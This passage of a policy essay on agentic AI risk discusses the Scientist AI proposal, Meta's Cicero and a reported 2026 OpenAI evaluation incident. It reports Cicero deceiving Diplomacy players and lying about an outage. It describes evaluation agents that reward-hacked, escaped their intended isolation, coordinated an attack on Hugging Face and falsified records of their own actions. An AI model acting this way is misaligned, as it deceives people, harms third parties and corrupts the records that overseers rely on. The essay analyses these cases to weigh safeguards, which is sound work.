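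The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but give no finished method for it. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The 2025 paper gives designing biological weapons as an example of misuse, and a system that understands all of science could be very useful for that.

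A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it what someone should do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and reports back what happened. Karnofsky's tools have the same weakness, because a programmer can replace the step that explains an action with one that performs it. The 2025 paper proposes using a second copy of the Scientist AI to block harmful answers, but says laws and security measures would also be needed.

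The proposed Scientist AI shows why a rule based on generality is a poor way to control agentic risk. The EU would almost certainly treat it as a general-purpose model, even though it would only answer questions, while many self-driving cars, which act on their own, would fall outside the general-purpose rules.

### A narrow agent that misled people

Meta's Cicero is an example of a narrow agent that could deceive. Meta built it to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies to win but often betray them. Cicero combined a fairly small language model, which Meta had fine-tuned on messages from about 40,000 games, with a separate program that planned its moves. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that it had played 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

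Meta tried to make Cicero honest by training it to write messages that matched its planned moves. Peter Park and colleagues later examined its games and found that it still misled people. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend them there if anyone invaded, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany. In another game, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, and it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

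Diplomacy rewards deception, so Cicero's behaviour does not show that narrow agents are usually dishonest. It may also have broken some promises because its plans changed after it made them. But the example shows that an agent trained for one task can still mislead people when that helps it succeed, even if its developers have tried to make it honest.

The harm stayed inside the game, possibly because Cicero had little ability outside Diplomacy or because it could only send messages and move pieces. Its games can't show which limit mattered more. A much more capable model with the same restrictions might have used its messages to persuade a player to act outside the game.

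### A narrow task for general agents

In July 2026 OpenAI used tens of thousands of AI agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent's one bounded task was to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The European Commission later asked about this incident, among others.

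The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

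The trouble usually began with agents that had been given impossible tasks, which the makers of the evaluation had included by mistake. These agents looked for ways to cheat and soon found how to produce the expected answers, but they thought the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI does not seem to have been running the check they were trying to get past.

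The incident resembles reward hacking on a very large scale. The agents kept working toward their assigned result, but most of what they did was unrelated to the assigned method. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent several hours on the message board joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

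Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The investigators found this in at least 7% of the records they examined, though every case they noticed was a small test. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. They usually tried to deceive the automatic scorer. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but false records also mislead any person who relies on them.

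OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR said that any important removals were mentioned. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

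One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and the task involved hacking, so an agent that books hotel rooms might behave very differently. But The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

The task was narrow, but OpenAI's instructions did not remove the agents' abilities to plan, write software, read research papers and divide up work. The same problem could affect a product that is narrow only because its seller tells a general-purpose model to stay on one subject. Such an agent would not qualify for Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems. The strict liability he proposes would also cover systems that a company creates and tests in-house, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts research.

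### What limits agentic risk

Narrow abilities limit the harm an agent can do only if it lacks the abilities needed to cause that harm. Cicero could not have attacked a company's servers, but an agent trained only for cybersecurity might be able to, even if it knew nothing about history or medicine. An agent with narrow abilities can also still cheat at its own task. Narrow abilities help most when the task is harmless and the developer trains the system from scratch, because fine-tuning a general-purpose model leaves most of its other abilities in place.

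Limits on access are more useful across different tasks. Aidoc's software can send an alert to a hospital but can't change a patient's treatment, so its mistakes can only affect treatment through a doctor. But the limits have to work in practice. OpenAI intended its agents to be isolated from each other, and they were capable enough to find a way around that. More capable agents need stronger restrictions.

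Limiting how long agents run may also help, but the evidence is weaker. Many of the OpenAI agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified, and the attack then slowed sharply. METR does not know why so many runs stopped at once, and the agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, which could also explain the slowdown. Ending a run also does not remove what the agent has already shared. The message board preserved the agents' work, and the agent that started it passed its research to another with a larger budget. Developers therefore have to limit what agents can leave for others as well as how long each one runs.

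Removing goals could reduce agentic risk more than any of these measures, because a system with no preferred outcome has no reason to break out of a test or fool a scorer. It would also let developers keep the benefits of a general-purpose model. But nobody has yet shown that a Scientist AI can match today's best models, and a user could add goals with a simple program.

Limiting access is the best-supported safeguard for agents that companies can build now, provided the developer enforces the limits outside the model instead of relying on instructions. Narrowing an agent's abilities is a useful second safeguard because a less capable agent is easier to contain. Shorter runs may also add some protection. A general-purpose model that can only send text to a careful reader may therefore pose less agentic risk than a specialised cybersecurity agent with open internet access.
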